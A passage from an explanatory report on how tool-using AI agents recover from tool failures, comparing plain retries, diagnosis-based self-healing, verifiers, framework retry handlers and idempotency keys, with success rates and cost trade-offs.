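| Two recovery attempts | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Five recovery attempts | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Two plain retries did about as well as one recovery attempt guided by a diagnosis of the error, so diagnosis matters most when attempts are scarce or expensive. When Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed either the error classification or the responses matched to each class, success fell from 99.3 to 95.7 percent. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from choosing a suitable response.

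Self-healing had its lowest success rates in runs that hit timeouts (79.3 percent) or unavailable tools (75.3 percent), but it still beat plain retries, which succeeded 62.9 and 64.4 percent of the time. It solved every case of outdated or contradictory data, but it probably wouldn't get perfect scores elsewhere, because the researchers wrote both the faults and the rules for fixing them.

The simulation also draws faults again for each recovery attempt, so plain retries fixed 73 percent of the runs with outdated data. In practice, a second request would often return the same old record. The comparison therefore overstates the benefit of plain retries and could understate the value of diagnosis when faults persist.

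The verifier added one call to a typical run but made no difference to success when tools reported their failures. In a separate test with plausible but wrong values, it reduced undetected errors from 17.6 percent to zero. But it checked results against the benchmark's own success criteria, which a verifier in real use wouldn't have.

These main tests did not use a language model. A smaller trial used a live model on 15 tasks with simulated tools. Plain retries, new plans and self-healing all completed every run, so the trial shows that the software works with a real model, but not that it does better than plain retries.

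### Retry handlers in agent frameworks

Most developers would start with the error handling their framework provides. Woo and colleagues say the client is currently responsible for recovery. Of the frameworks they list, Google's Agent Development Kit and LangChain offer automatic retries, while the OpenAI Agents SDK passes the error to the model.

The trials above don't test any of these products. Mazumder and Lia, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal, wrote their own retry code, and their results depend on faults that clear quickly. The success of the OpenAI approach should depend more on the wording and placement of the message, since Woo and colleagues found that moving the same advice elsewhere in the conversation could reverse a model's behaviour.

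A retry handler also wastes requests and time when a failure lasts. If it repeats each failed call three times, after waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, every call to a service that is down produces four requests and at least seven seconds of delay before the model receives the error. A handler could avoid most of this by recording that the service is down and returning the error immediately.

Automatically retrying a write can repeat the action, as it did in Li's tests, which is a more serious risk than delay. A handler should therefore retry a write only if the service accepts an idempotency key and the handler sends the same key each time.

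### Comparing the remedies

Nobody has tested all these remedies on the same agent with the same faults, so their gains can't be ranked by size. They do address different problems:

| Remedy | Most useful for | Cost | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries | Brief failures of read-only calls | Extra requests and waiting after a failure | Duplicate writes, overloaded services |
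| Recovery advice in the prompt | Reported errors, finding a substitute | A longer prompt on every model call | Responses to errors that the advice misclassifies |
| Training on failures | Small models that handle errors badly | Many practice runs before deployment | Persistence when the agent should stop |
| Diagnosis by software | Several kinds of failure, few attempts | Rules for each kind of failure | Recovery after a wrong diagnosis |
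| A verifier or monitor | Unsupported answers, some bad data | Extra model calls, often when nothing has failed | Correct answers that it rejects |
| Idempotency keys | Writes with an unknown outcome | Support from the service | Little, if every attempt reuses the key |

Extra calls achieve less when tools rarely fail. At fault rates of up to 30 percent, Suresh Babu and Agrawal's software used about one more call per run than plain retries and completed 1.2 more tasks per hundred, or roughly 80 extra calls for each additional task. At higher fault rates, each additional task took about ten extra calls. The RetryRealistic monitor uses more calls, with an average of 6.4 model calls per run.

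The benefit of training and advice also shrinks as tools become more reliable. In Chen and colleagues' test with the extra tools left out, training and advice together added 22 points when 40 percent of calls had faults and 9 points when 5 percent did. In the office email benchmark, only 0.3 percent of calls failed. For an agent with tools that reliable, retries and advice that appear only after an error are probably more worthwhile than a check on every run.
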